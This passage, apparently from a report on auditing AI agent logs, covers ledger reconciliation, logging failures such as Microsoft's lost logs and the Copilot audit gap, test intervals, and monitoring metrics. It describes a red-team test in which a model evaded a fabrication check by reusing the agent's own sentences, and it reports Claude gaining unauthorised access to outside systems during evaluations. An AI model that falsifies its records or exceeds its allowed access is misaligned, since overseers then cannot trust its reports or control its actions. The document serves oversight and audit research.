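In the first test, most of the 37 false alarms had one cause. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so it appears in the harness's record but not in the logged messages. Dai and colleagues had anticipated this and exempted that output in one format, but they extended the exemption to two others only after seeing the results. The false-alarm rate of 1 in 115 therefore makes the system look more accurate than it would be on an unfamiliar harness, where a firm should expect a number closer to 37 at first.

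The second test is better evidence because nobody could adjust the rules afterwards. The checks found all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. They also flagged every record that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different task, so the absence of false alarms doesn't mean the rules were too lenient.

The "0 of 84" figure covers only the check for inventions and rewrites. The check for omissions correctly reported 15 of those 84 records, all from SWE-agent, because they lacked tool calls that the model had made. But 19 records had this fault, so the check missed four of them. It was less reliable on accidental omissions than on those the researchers had planted.

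Dai and colleagues also attacked their own system. They gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one fabrication to each of 100 records without being detected. The 65 attempts that used new text all failed, but the 35 that reused a sentence the agent had written all succeeded, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence. After a small repair, the check caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

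The hardest case was a harness that gave the model the same false result it wrote in its record. In these runs, a program changed the output of a failed test to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The logged messages therefore contained the false result too, and comparing them with the record showed no discrepancy. But the ledger had also recorded the test process's exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 normal runs. For the document agent, the equivalent would be a harness that reports a successful delivery to the model when the mail gateway has rejected the message.

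The ledger has to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, and most of that data is a full copy of those records. Dai and colleagues' implementation stored 2.78 times as much, because some harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the system kept each version. Passing messages through the logging proxy added about one millisecond per call.

These results are strong but come from a narrow setting. Every task involved programming, none lasted more than seven minutes, and one team ran all the sandboxes. The ledger records local processes and files, so it could show that a program contacted a mail server but not what the recipient received. The document agent's firm would also need its gateway log.

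### Preventing gaps

Some designs try to make omissions impossible, or at least obvious, as they happen. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate witnesses at the points an agent's work must pass through, such as calls to the model and calls to tools. Each witness numbers what it observes, so if the witness for tool calls has entries 56 and 58, an auditor knows that 57 is missing. The method works only for channels that have a witness.

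Another approach is to withhold permission until the decision is recorded. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether each tool call may go ahead. It saves each decision to a database before answering, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw crashed, froze and disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and the log contained every decision that reached the agent's software. In a control version, which answered before the data was safely on disk, seven decisions were lost over five runs, but every hash chain still verified.

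An entry in Shaw's log doesn't prove that the action took place, because the log included 287 decisions that never reached the software asking for them and 4,548 that arrived after the deadline. The guarantee that the log is complete also holds only if the agent's software refuses to act without a decision. By default, the product lets the software proceed and leave a marker. On the laptop Shaw used, one customer could typically make about 58 decisions per second, which is plenty for a law firm but might not be enough for a bank.

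### When the operator also controls the second writer

The IT department that runs the firm's mail gateway is independent of the team that runs the agent, but both work for the same firm. A client who suspects the firm has little reason to trust one department's log over another's. Dai and colleagues likewise assume that whoever runs the sandbox is honest.

One answer is to use a record that the operator can't change. Dai and colleagues repeated both checks using the model provider's stored copies instead of their own ledger, and reached the same findings on all 84 runs. However, for two harnesses that received the model's replies as a stream, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The provider also sees only the messages, so it wouldn't detect a harness that gave the model false information. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no outside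 provider to supply copies.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call keep the record. The service signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt. This suits someone whose agent runs on another company's servers. It would help the law firm's client less, because the firm both owns and runs the document agent, so the client would depend on the firm to decrypt the receipts.

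Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts, and that a service could collude with the operator. Valid receipts prove that the calls they cover happened, but not that there were no other calls.

The gateway log gives the firm's own management good evidence of whether the agent team's records are complete. A regulator or client needs at least one record from outside the firm, and for many kinds of action nobody yet keeps such a record.

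### Actions that bypass both records

Two logs can agree and still omit the same action. For example, if the agent uploaded a document through a website, neither the harness's email entries nor the mail gateway's records would include it. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) shows how well reconciliation works when the second record is good. After 48 runs, the researchers deleted tool calls from copies of the records and compared the copies with a list kept by the component that dispatched the calls. The comparison found every deletion and raised no false alarms. But the paper also notes that this method would miss an omission shared by both records, or an outside effect that neither captured.

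The most direct safeguard is to block every route that bypasses the log. Dai and colleagues ran the GPT-5.5 tests in an environment whose only network connection led through their logging proxy, and no connection by any other route succeeded in the 84 runs. A firm could similarly block all of the agent's outgoing traffic except through gateways that keep logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. An auditor could then check that the gateway ran the published version without relying on the operator's word. A stolen key or a route outside the protected area would still defeat this arrangement. Zhao accepts that no audit can rule out activity that bypassed every recorded path.

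Where some loss is unavoidable, it may be possible to estimate how much is missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applies this idea to logs. One source is the activity logs. The other is the end state, meaning the changes and sent messages that remain when the agent has finished. The estimate is:

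actions in neither source = (only in the logs × only in the end state) ÷ in both

If 60 actions appear in both the logs and the end state, 20 only in the logs and 15 only in the end state, then about 20 × 15 ÷ 60 = 5 actions appear in neither, and the agent probably took about 100 actions in all.

Theodoro tested this by replaying agents' work while repeatedly shutting down the software that collected their logs. The 95% range around the estimate contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical faults, many probably because the laptop was asleep or low on battery. Counting those runs as failures makes the result 269 of 300. The end state was essential, since two activity logs that lost data in the same outages gave a correct range in only 10 of the 277 runs.

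In a simulation where 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, a related estimate from three logs was right 93% of the time, while counting gaps in the gateway's numbering was almost never right. But the method needs six conditions, including exact matching of entries between logs, and its output doesn't show when one fails. In another simulation, where the logs were slightly more likely to lose actions that the end state didn't show, the range was right only 19% of the time.

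The estimate suits accidental losses. Its central assumption fails if an agent or operator deliberately hides certain actions from every source. Even when the estimate works, it gives only the number of missing actions, so the firm could learn that about five emails were missing but not that tx-23 was one of them.

### A second store of personal data

A second record can also do harm. The ledger in Dai and colleagues' experiments held every message to and from the model. At a law firm, such a ledger would hold another copy of passages from clients' confidential papers, in a system run by people who may have no other reason to read them. An intruder could steal that copy, and it would be one more place to search when somebody exercises a legal right to have their data erased.

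Zhao answers that the second record should contain only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on who can read it and how long the firm keeps it. To check emails against P-7, the gateway has to record the time, the sending program, the recipient and the attachment's hash. It doesn't need to record the email's text or the attachment itself. The result about missing fields limits how much the firm can remove. If it also removed the recipient, nobody could use the log to check P-7.

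Figuera's receipts contain hashes of what the agent sent and received, and encryption hides even those from everyone but the owner. Hashing alone protects a long document better than a recipient's address, because somebody who suspected that the firm had written to a particular newspaper could hash the newspaper's address and search the log for a match. Nian and colleagues list redaction, encryption and hashing as ways to reduce the intrusion, but acknowledge that they haven't established which of these preserve enough detail for an audit.

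Retention is harder to settle, because an auditor can check two logs against each other only while both exist. If the firm deletes gateway entries after a month to protect its correspondents, an auditor who arrives in June can't test whether the agent log for March is complete. The firm could reconcile the logs every week, keep the results and any unmatched entries, and delete the rest. The firm would then hold far less personal data, but the auditor would have to trust its reconciliation unless somebody outside the firm did it.

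## Proof that logging keeps working over time

If the firm reconciles its agent log with its gateway log for March and every email matches, it knows the log was complete in March. An update to the harness in April could break the logging, and the firm might not find out until somebody compared the logs again. A client deciding whether to let the agent handle its papers for the next two years needs evidence that covers more than one month.

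Auditors distinguish the design of a control from its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when working as intended. It operates effectively if it worked as intended throughout a stated period. Suppose the harness code that records every external email stops running for ten days in April. The control was well designed but did not operate effectively throughout the month.

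### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

Companies that run software for other businesses often give their customers a SOC 2 report. For this report, an independent accountant uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants to examine the company's controls for security, and sometimes for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

A Type 1 report assesses the design of controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report assesses both their design and whether they operated effectively over a period. Many customers prefer a Type 2 report for this reason, according to *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, a guide by the accounting firm Wolf & Company. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the parts of a Type 2 report: a description of the system, management's written assertion that the controls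 operated effectively throughout the period, the auditor's opinion, and a description of the auditor's tests and their results.

A customer who cares about logs should start with the description of the tests in the audit report. The opinion at the front could have the same wording whether the auditor looked at a screenshot of a logging setting or matched a year of emails with log entries.

The length of the period also matters, because a clean report for a short period is weak evidence about rare failures. Wolf & Company says the period is usually 12 months but can range from six to 18. The report on ANS Group (2025), a British IT company, covers the 12 months to 31 July 2025, while the one on QuesTek Innovations (2025) covers only three, from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024. Suppose a logger fails silently once every two years on average, at random times. An auditor who noticed every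 failure would still have an 88% chance of seeing none in three months and a 61% chance of seeing none in a year.

The report may also leave out some of the relevant controls. If a company relies on another provider, its management can choose to include that provider's controls in the report or carve them out. For example, the supplier of a document agent could store the agent's log with a cloud company and carve that company out. The supplier's report could then be clean and accurate even for a year in which the cloud company lost part of the log.

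### What a sample can miss

Auditors usually test a sample of items. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2025), which US government auditors use for the accounts of federal agencies, gives sample sizes for controls that operate more often than weekly. It isn't guidance for SOC 2 reports, but the statistics are the same. If an auditor draws 45 items at random and the control worked for all of them, the auditor can be 90% confident that it failed for no more than 5% of all items. If the control had failed for 5% of items, a random sample of 45 would contain no failures only about one time in ten (0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10). To accept one failure in the sample, the auditor needs 78 items.

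The firm's agent sends about 400 emails a month, or 4,800 a year, so a sample of 45 with no failures would be consistent with up to 240 failures over the year. If the harness failed to log one email in fifty, the sample would include no unlogged emails about 40% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the auditor samples from the gateway log, because the agent log has no entries for the unlogged emails. GAO tells auditors to test whether a population is complete before sampling from it. For the agent log, that means comparing it with another record.

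Random samples also often miss short outages. If the logger stopped for three days in the year, about 40 emails would be missing, and a sample of 45 from the gateway log would have only a 31% chance of including one of them. Counting the logger's entries for each day would reveal the gap, provided the agent normally sends emails every day.

If the firm can't produce the evidence for a sampled item and auditors can't test the item another way, GAO tells them to count it as a failure of the control. Zhao's verdict on tx-31, the email whose grant log the firm lost, was "undecidable". That verdict is compatible with GAO's rule because it is about whether the email violated the policy, while the rule is about whether an auditor can rely on the control. GAO also doesn't accept a lack of detected errors in the accounts as evidence that a control works. By the same reasoning, a lack of complaints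 about missing entries doesn't show that the firm's logger works.

### Microsoft's lost logs in September 2024

Microsoft's cloud customers use its logs to see who has signed in to their systems and what they did there. Some of the programs that collect these logs began to malfunction around 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, according to a Microsoft review quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*. Microsoft calls these programs monitoring agents, but they don't use AI.

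Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month* quotes the technical explanation for the loss. Microsoft had changed its log collection service to deal with an unrelated limit. The change caused a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other and none can continue. The part that uploaded the logs gradually froze, but the rest kept collecting entries and saving them in a local cache. When a cache was full, the program overwrote the oldest entries. Restarting the program cleared the deadlock and uploaded whatever was still in the cache, but the overwritten entries were permanently lost.

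Microsoft detected the fault on 5 September, within three days, but the losses continued for weeks. Its engineers had a workaround by 19 September, but periodically restarting the programs or their servers was only partly effective. *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024), by the security company Mitiga, gives the dates for each service. Five of the eight gaps began after Microsoft had detected the fault.

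| Service | Incomplete records | Dates in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entra | Sign-ins and user activity | 5 September to 3 October |
| Sentinel | Security alerts | 5 September to 3 October |
| Healthcare APIs | Diagnostic logs | 7 to 20 September |
| Trusted Signing | Digital signatures made | 8 to 27 September |
| Virtual Desktop | Application logs | 14 to 29 September |

Customers had little chance of noticing the missing logs themselves. The services stayed online because the fault affected only log collection, according to the notice quoted in Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. Entra's sign-in records also reached three of Microsoft's security products through a shared route, so a customer who compared two of these products might have found the same entries missing from both. The gap in Trusted Signing led Microsoft to undercharge some customers,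 and a customer who kept its own count of signatures could have noticed the difference on the bill.

The losses became public in October, when Business Insider reported on Microsoft's notices to customers. Microsoft said it had informed everyone affected, but Cybersecurity Dive quoted a security researcher, Kevin Beaumont, who knew of two customers that had lost data and hadn't heard from Microsoft. Petri reports that Microsoft planned to monitor the health of its logging and close gaps in its end-to-end testing, which follows data through the whole system.

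Two other security companies have reported similar faults on a smaller scale. In January 2026, a background task that delivered customers' Microsoft 365 records to WatchGuard's monitoring service malfunctioned for 56 hours, according to WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026). Trend Micro described an update that could prevent its recording component from starting. Affected computers kept their real-time protection but sent no activity records, and the missing data never arrived. Rebooting cleared Microsoft's fault but didn't reliably fix this one.

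### File access missing from Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise an organisation's files. The audit log is supposed to show which files it has read for each user. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio discovered by accident, while testing a product that depended on the log, that some of Copilot's file access was missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that certain requests led Copilot to read a file and return information from it without recording the access. A user could cause this deliberately, but it could also happen by chance.

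Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August. According to Korman, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had already reported it about a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", as AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* also records, and told Korman it did not plan to inform customers. Heise's *AI assistant*, a German news report, found that Microsoft had told neither customers nor the public. An organisation that used Copilot before the fix may therefore have gaps in its log that it doesn't know about.

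The two failures call for different tests. In 2024, a working system broke on a particular day, and a restart could get it running again. Copilot's logging handled most requests correctly but one kind incorrectly for as long as the flaw existed. The log kept growing, so a check for new entries would have passed every day.

### The time a failure goes unnoticed

Safety engineers have a method for choosing how often to test their equipment. An emergency valve on a gas pipe may stay open for years, and nobody knows whether it would close until somebody tries it. The standard IEC 61508, on the functional safety of electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment that has to act no more than once a year, each level sets a range for the average probability that the equipment will fail when needed.

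| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

For equipment in frequent or continuous use, which would include a busy agent's logger, the standard instead uses bands of dangerous failures per hour. But the calculation behind the first set of bands is also useful for logs. Let λ be the average number of silent failures per year and T the time between tests, in years. A failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average the device is down for half the interval before somebody finds out:

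average share of time down ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

If the firm's logger fails silently once every two years, λ is 0.5 per year. With monthly tests, the logger is down for 0.5 × (1/12) ÷ 2, or about 2% of the time, which is about 15 days every two years.

With yearly tests, the approximation gives 25%. That is too high, because a logger that has already failed can't fail again before the next test. The exact formula allows for this:

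average share of time down = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

| Time between tests | Share of time down | Unlogged emails a year, out of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 21% | About 1,020 |
| One month | 2.1% | About 100 |
| One week | 0.5% | About 23 |
| One day | 0.07% | About 3 |

These figures assume that failures occur at a constant average rate, each failure stops the logging completely, every test finds any failure present, and repairs take no time. The last column also assumes that the agent sends emails evenly through the year. None of these assumptions fits the Microsoft cases very well.

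Repair time can matter more than test frequency. After detecting its fault in 2024, Microsoft took about two weeks to deploy even a partial workaround. If the firm also needed two weeks for each repair, its logger would be down about 4% of the time with monthly tests and still about 2% with daily ones. The firm could avoid most of the resulting loss of logs by suspending the agent's email tool until the logger worked again.

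Failures that routine tests miss also add substantial downtime. Suppose the monthly test finds 90% of failures, and the other 10% continue until a thorough annual audit. The failures the test finds keep the logger down for about 1.9% of the time, while those it misses keep it down for 2.5%, despite being much rarer. Testing daily instead of monthly would remove almost all of the 1.9% but none of the 2.5%.

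The constant rate is the hardest assumption to defend. It suits mechanical and electronic parts, which fail at random, but software has faults that recur whenever the same conditions occur. IEC 61508 classes these as systematic failures, to be prevented through careful development. Microsoft's 2024 fault began with a change to its own software, so a firm should test its logger after every update as well as on fixed dates. The formula doesn't apply at all to the Copilot flaw, which affected only some requests.

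The firm is also unlikely to know λ, because a logger with no known failures may have had several that nobody detected. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing test intervals than for certifying a logger. A result of 2% is within the band for level 1, but the firm couldn't claim that level from a calculation alone, because IEC 61508 also has requirements for how an organisation designs, develops and manages the equipment.

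### Four tests for a running logger

A heartbeat is a short signal that a program sends at regular intervals, and another system raises an alarm if it doesn't arrive. This can reveal a crashed logger within minutes, in time for the kind of alert that NIST's AU-5 requires. But in the 2024 incident, the programs were still running and collecting data, so a heartbeat from one of their working parts could have continued while the logs weren't being delivered. It is safer to write the heartbeat into the log as an ordinary entry and check that it reaches the final store. Even this check may miss a partial fault. If the system lost one entry in fifty, it would occasionally lose a heartbeat too, but many alarms are set to ignore a single missed signal.

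If log entries are numbered, an entry that later disappears leaves a gap in the sequence. The gap is visible only once an entry with a higher number arrives, so numbering doesn't reveal that the latest entries are missing. Numbering would have helped customers find the entries that Microsoft's programs overwrote, because newer entries eventually arrived. It doesn't help with an event that the harness never recorded.

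A seeded event is a harmless test action, known in advance. The document agent could email a dummy attachment to an address the firm controls, and a separate program could check the log store for the matching entry. This tests every step from the action to the stored record. It would probably have revealed the 2024 fault quickly, although the firm would have needed to run seeded events on every machine because the fault affected only some machines.

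A seeded event tests only the conditions it creates. Ordinary requests for summaries would not have revealed the Copilot flaw, because Copilot logged those correctly. SWE-agent, the harness in which Dai and colleagues found missing tool calls, dropped them mainly when the model sent several at once. A firm that seeded one call at a time could have missed the fault however often it ran the test.

Routine reconciliation compares the log with a second writer's record every day or week, rather than only at an audit. It is the only one of the four tests that checks the agent's real actions, so it can find faults that nobody thought to test for. It depends on the second record being separate, because two logs sent through the same upload program can lose the same entries, as Microsoft's customers might have found. When Copilot read a file, the audit log by design recorded only Copilot activity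 and not also the user opening the file, so the log had no second entry to compare.

Whoever runs the comparison must also decide how long to wait for late entries. Microsoft's workaround delayed some logs, so comparing records after an hour could have produced false alarms. Waiting a week would have avoided them, but a real fault could then have caused damage for another week.

| Failure | Heartbeat | Entry numbers | Seeded events | Reconciliation |
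|---|---|---|---|---|
| The logger crashes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The logger saves entries but doesn't upload them | Only if the heartbeat travels with the entries | Only once later entries arrive | Yes, on the affected machine | Yes |
| The harness skips one call in fifty when busy | Probably not | No | Only with many events at busy times | Yes |
| The harness never logs one kind of request | No | No | Only if the events include that kind | Yes, if the second writer records it |
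| The agent uses a route that neither record covers | No | No | Only if an event uses that route | No |

A reasonable arrangement for the document agent would be a heartbeat every minute, a few seeded emails a day and a weekly comparison with the gateway log. The heartbeat limits how long a total failure can last, and the comparison finds partial failures. Somebody should also read a few entries, because a logger could leave the recipient field blank and still pass all four tests if none of them compares that field.

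### The rule of three

Even if every seeded event appears in the log, the firm can't conclude that the logger never misses anything. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a rule for surgeons with the same problem, who have performed an operation many times without a particular complication. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3 ÷ n.

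The rule is derived from the chance that the logger misses none of n events, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if it misses each event independently with probability p. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. GAO's sample of 45 comes from the same calculation with 90% confidence.

With 300 seeded events and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1%. If the true rate were higher, a perfect run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. For an agent that sends 400 emails a month, a 1% miss rate would mean four unlogged emails each month, so the firm might want a lower limit. A limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 seeded events without a miss. One miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the firm should also find out what caused the miss.

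The result applies to real emails only if the seeded events resemble them. If the firm sent all 300 at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, it wouldn't find out whether the harness drops calls when it is busy. If it sent only small text files, it could miss failures with the large scans that lawyers mostly send. The seeded events should match the mix of real activity, including its times, file types and combinations of tool calls. The harness shouldn't be able to recognise them, because otherwise an operator who wanted to hide something could log every seeded event and leave out real ones.

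Even a good mix of test events can hide a fault that affects only one kind of request. If the firm divides the 300 events equally among five kinds and sees no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1% for the mixture but 5% for each kind. If one of those kinds triggered a flaw like Copilot's, all 60 of its events would go missing and the firm would notice at once. The danger is that such a flaw affects a kind of request that the test left out.

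If the firm sends all 300 events on one afternoon, it has good evidence of whether logging worked that afternoon. Sending one event a day for 300 days gives weaker evidence about each day, but it covers most of a year and would probably reveal any outage longer than a day.

### An agent ledger under load

A logger that works perfectly in a test may lose entries in use because several programs write to it at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this on a system that checks an agent's commands before they run. The system adds each decision, execution and result to a ledger, a text file with one entry per line. In the main benchmark, which ran one action at a time, the ledger recorded every required stage of every action.

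Jing then had several writers add entries at the same time.

| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost before the fix | Entries lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0 |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0 |

The losses raised no alarm. Another 12 lines were damaged, and the program that read the ledger skipped any line it couldn't parse. Jing's remedy for the damaged lines was a separate check that counts them, because otherwise nobody would learn that the ledger was incomplete.

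To stop the losses, Jing added a lock that lets only one writer use the file at a time, and made each writer wait until its entry was on disk. The ledger then lost nothing in five repetitions at each number of writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A law firm's agents would collide less often than writers in a stress test, since each agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. But agents sharing an unlocked file could still lose entries, and an acceptance test with one agent would not reveal the problem.

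The ledger also slowed as it grew. The system looks up earlier decisions before it lets an agent act, and at 50,000 entries, finding a recent one took 164 milliseconds. Jing changed the search to start from the end of the file, which cut this to under one millisecond. Finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds, down from 676. Jing estimates that an organisation that checks a few hundred actions a day would reach 50,000 entries within a month or two. A firm that tested its logger only in the first week would miss this slowdown, and might later be tempted to delete old entries to speed the agent up.

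Jing's tests also had silent faults. After a software change, one test no longer broke the part of the system it was meant to break, but its results looked plausible at first. In the runs of about a day, much of the measured slowdown came from the test program, which kept reading the entire ledger to find the last entry. A firm that relies on seeded events should therefore switch off its logger on a test system now and then, to confirm that somebody gets an alert.

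Jing's measurements show that a simple shared file can lose a large share of its entries, but they all come from one Windows computer, and the longest runs lasted 24 hours. It is not known how often agent ledgers in real companies lose entries.

### Recorders that the law requires somebody to test

The AI Act doesn't prescribe a test for whether an agent's log is still working. Laws in some other fields do require recorders to be tested, because investigators or regulators depend on them.

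Aircraft carry flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders for use after an accident. Annex 6 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation requires a check of the recorders' built-in test features before the first flight of each day and an inspection of the recording system, normally every year. The national authority can extend the interval to two years for systems that have proved reliable and monitor themselves. For the flight data recorder, an inspector examines the data from a complete flight to see whether the recorded values are valid. This would reveal a sensor that had been sending the same wrong altitude for months, which a check that the recorder is switched on would miss.

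Lorries and coaches in the EU carry tachographs, which record speed, distance and drivers' working hours. Under Article 23 of Regulation (EU) No 165/2014, an approved workshop must inspect each tachograph at least every two years. The workshop checks that the device works properly, that its seals are intact and that nobody has attached equipment to manipulate it. Transport companies have an interest in tachographs that under-report driving time, so the regulation obliges member states to guard against conflicts of interest between workshops and transport companies. If a tachograph breaks down, the company must have it repaired as soon as circumstances permit. Until then, the driver must record the missing information by hand.

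The two-year interval would be far too long for the firm's agent. A logger that failed silently once every two years and was tested every two years would be down 37% of the time. Tachographs can go longer between inspections partly because they warn the driver about many faults. The workshop visit is mainly useful for finding faults and tampering that the device doesn't report.

Investment firms in the EU must report their trades to regulators, who use the reports to look for market abuse. Article 15 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 15 Methods and arrangements for reporting financial transactions*, requires these firms to have mechanisms for finding errors and omissions in their reports. The UK has its own version of the rule in the handbook of its financial regulator, the FCA. Firms must test their reporting process and regularly reconcile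 the trading records from their front office, where the trades take place, with data samples from the regulator. If the regulator doesn't provide samples, firms must use the reports they submitted.

| Recorder | Who tests it | How often | What the test compares or examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders | The aircraft operator | Built-in checks daily, full inspection normally every year | Recorded data from a real flight |
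| Tachographs | An approved workshop | At least every two years | The device, its seals and signs of manipulation |
| Securities transaction reports | The investment firm | "Regular", with no fixed interval | Trading records and the reports that reached the regulator |

The securities rule comes closest to what the document agent needs, because it requires a comparison between two sets of records. The samples come from the regulator, so the firm can't make its reports look complete by changing its own copy. But the firm still supplies the trading records, and a trade missing from both sets would go unnoticed. The equivalent for emails would be for a client to send the firm a list of messages it received from the agent, which the firm would look for in the agent log.

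Article 15 also requires an investment firm that discovers it has failed to report a trade to notify the regulator promptly. Without such a duty, customers may not learn that their logs are incomplete. In Korman's account of the Copilot flaw, Microsoft knew that some file access was missing from its customers' logs and had no plans to tell them.

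## Proof that monitoring detects what it should

Both the agent log and the gateway log recorded tx-23, the email that went to a press address on 6 March without a grant. Suppose nobody at the firm opened either log until an auditor arrived in June. The records would be complete and unaltered, but the press would have had the attachment for three months.

The firm would still have met most of its recording duties, because Article 12 of the AI Act and NIST's AU-12 cover making records rather than reading them. AU-6 does require regular review, but an employee could satisfy it by scrolling through the log every Friday without noticing anything.

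### Five measures of monitoring

A client who wants to know whether the firm's monitoring works needs at least five figures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Share of activity examined | Actions the monitor examined ÷ all actions in scope |
| Detection rate | Harmful actions that raised an alert ÷ harmful actions examined |
| False-alarm rate | Harmless actions that raised an alert ÷ harmless actions examined |
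| Time to detection | Time from the action until a person recognises the problem |
| Time to response | Time from that recognition until somebody limits the harm |

The detection rate covers only what the monitor examines. Suppose the harness logs 98% of the agent's actions and the monitor examines half of the log. The monitor raises an alert for 90% of the harmful actions it examines, and reviewers recognise 80% of those alerts as real. The firm would then catch 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 35%, of all harmful actions, though it could truthfully report a detection rate of 90%. The 35% figure holds only if harmful actions are equally common in the examined and unexamined halves of the log.

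The measured delays depend on which event counts as detection. Suppose the agent sent tx-23 at three on Friday afternoon, software raised an alert within a minute, and a lawyer read the alert at nine on Monday morning and phoned the newspaper at eleven. The time to detection was 66 hours and the time to response was two hours. A supplier that counted the alert itself as detection could advertise a detection time of one minute.

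Average delays can also mislead, because they leave out every incident that nobody has found yet. If a firm finds nine incidents after an hour each and misses one, its average time to detection is one hour. When somebody finds the missed incident after six months, the average jumps to about 18 days, although the monitoring hasn't changed. The longest delays are therefore worth publishing alongside the average.

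### A million actions, 100 of them harmful

Harmful actions are usually rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alerts than reviewers can handle. Suppose an organisation's agents perform a million actions in a month, 100 of them harmful. The monitor examines every action, detects 90% of the harmful ones, and raises a false alarm for 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then receive 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones that month.

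| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts, or 0.9%, are true. In general, if b is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

share of alerts that are true = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

If each alert takes five minutes to check, the month's alerts take about 841 hours, more than five people's full-time work. Reviewers spend over nine hours checking alerts for each real problem. One reviewer working 160 hours a month could check 1,920 alerts. If she checked them in random order, she would reach about 17 of the 90 true ones. The monitor's detection rate would still be 90%, but the organisation would learn of about 17% of the harmful actions.

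The same monitor would suit the law firm much better. If the firm's agent sends 400 emails a month and one of them is harmful, the monitor raises about four false alarms, which somebody can check in 20 minutes. About 18% of the alerts are true. This share is higher because harmful actions are 25 times as common at the law firm, not because the monitor is more accurate there.

### Why a detection rate cannot be a grade

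A monitor that flags every action has a detection rate of 100%. The table compares it with four others on the same million actions.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Original example | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Perfect detection | 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
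| Fewer false alarms | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Selective | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | About 100 | 37.5% |

The lone reviewer would do best with one of the two quieter monitors, but a grade based on detection alone would put the useless monitor joint first and the selective one last. With the selective monitor, she could check all 160 or so alerts in under two days and find 60 harmful actions instead of 17. With the monitor that has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, she would need about 91 hours to find all 90.

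The choice between those two depends on what the extra 30 actions are. Missing them may be acceptable if they are emails with mistyped addresses, but one of them could be a leak that ruins a client. A detection rate counts both kinds of miss equally, so a firm would need to report separate rates for different kinds of harm.

A second automated check on the alerts can also reduce how much reviewers have to read. If it has the same error rates as the original monitor, it passes on 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so nearly half of what the reviewers see is real. But the organisation then misses 19 harmful actions instead of 10. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two similar models could misjudge the same harmless actions, and the second check would then remove fewer false alerts.

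### How Anthropic missed an incident

In 2026, Anthropic ran a two-stage search of its own records for incidents. On 30 July, it had disclosed three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found these cases and missed a fourth. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) from runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. To save time, it relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from other runs with access. Anthropic found the set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates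 AI models. The set contained an incident from January, at least six months earlier.

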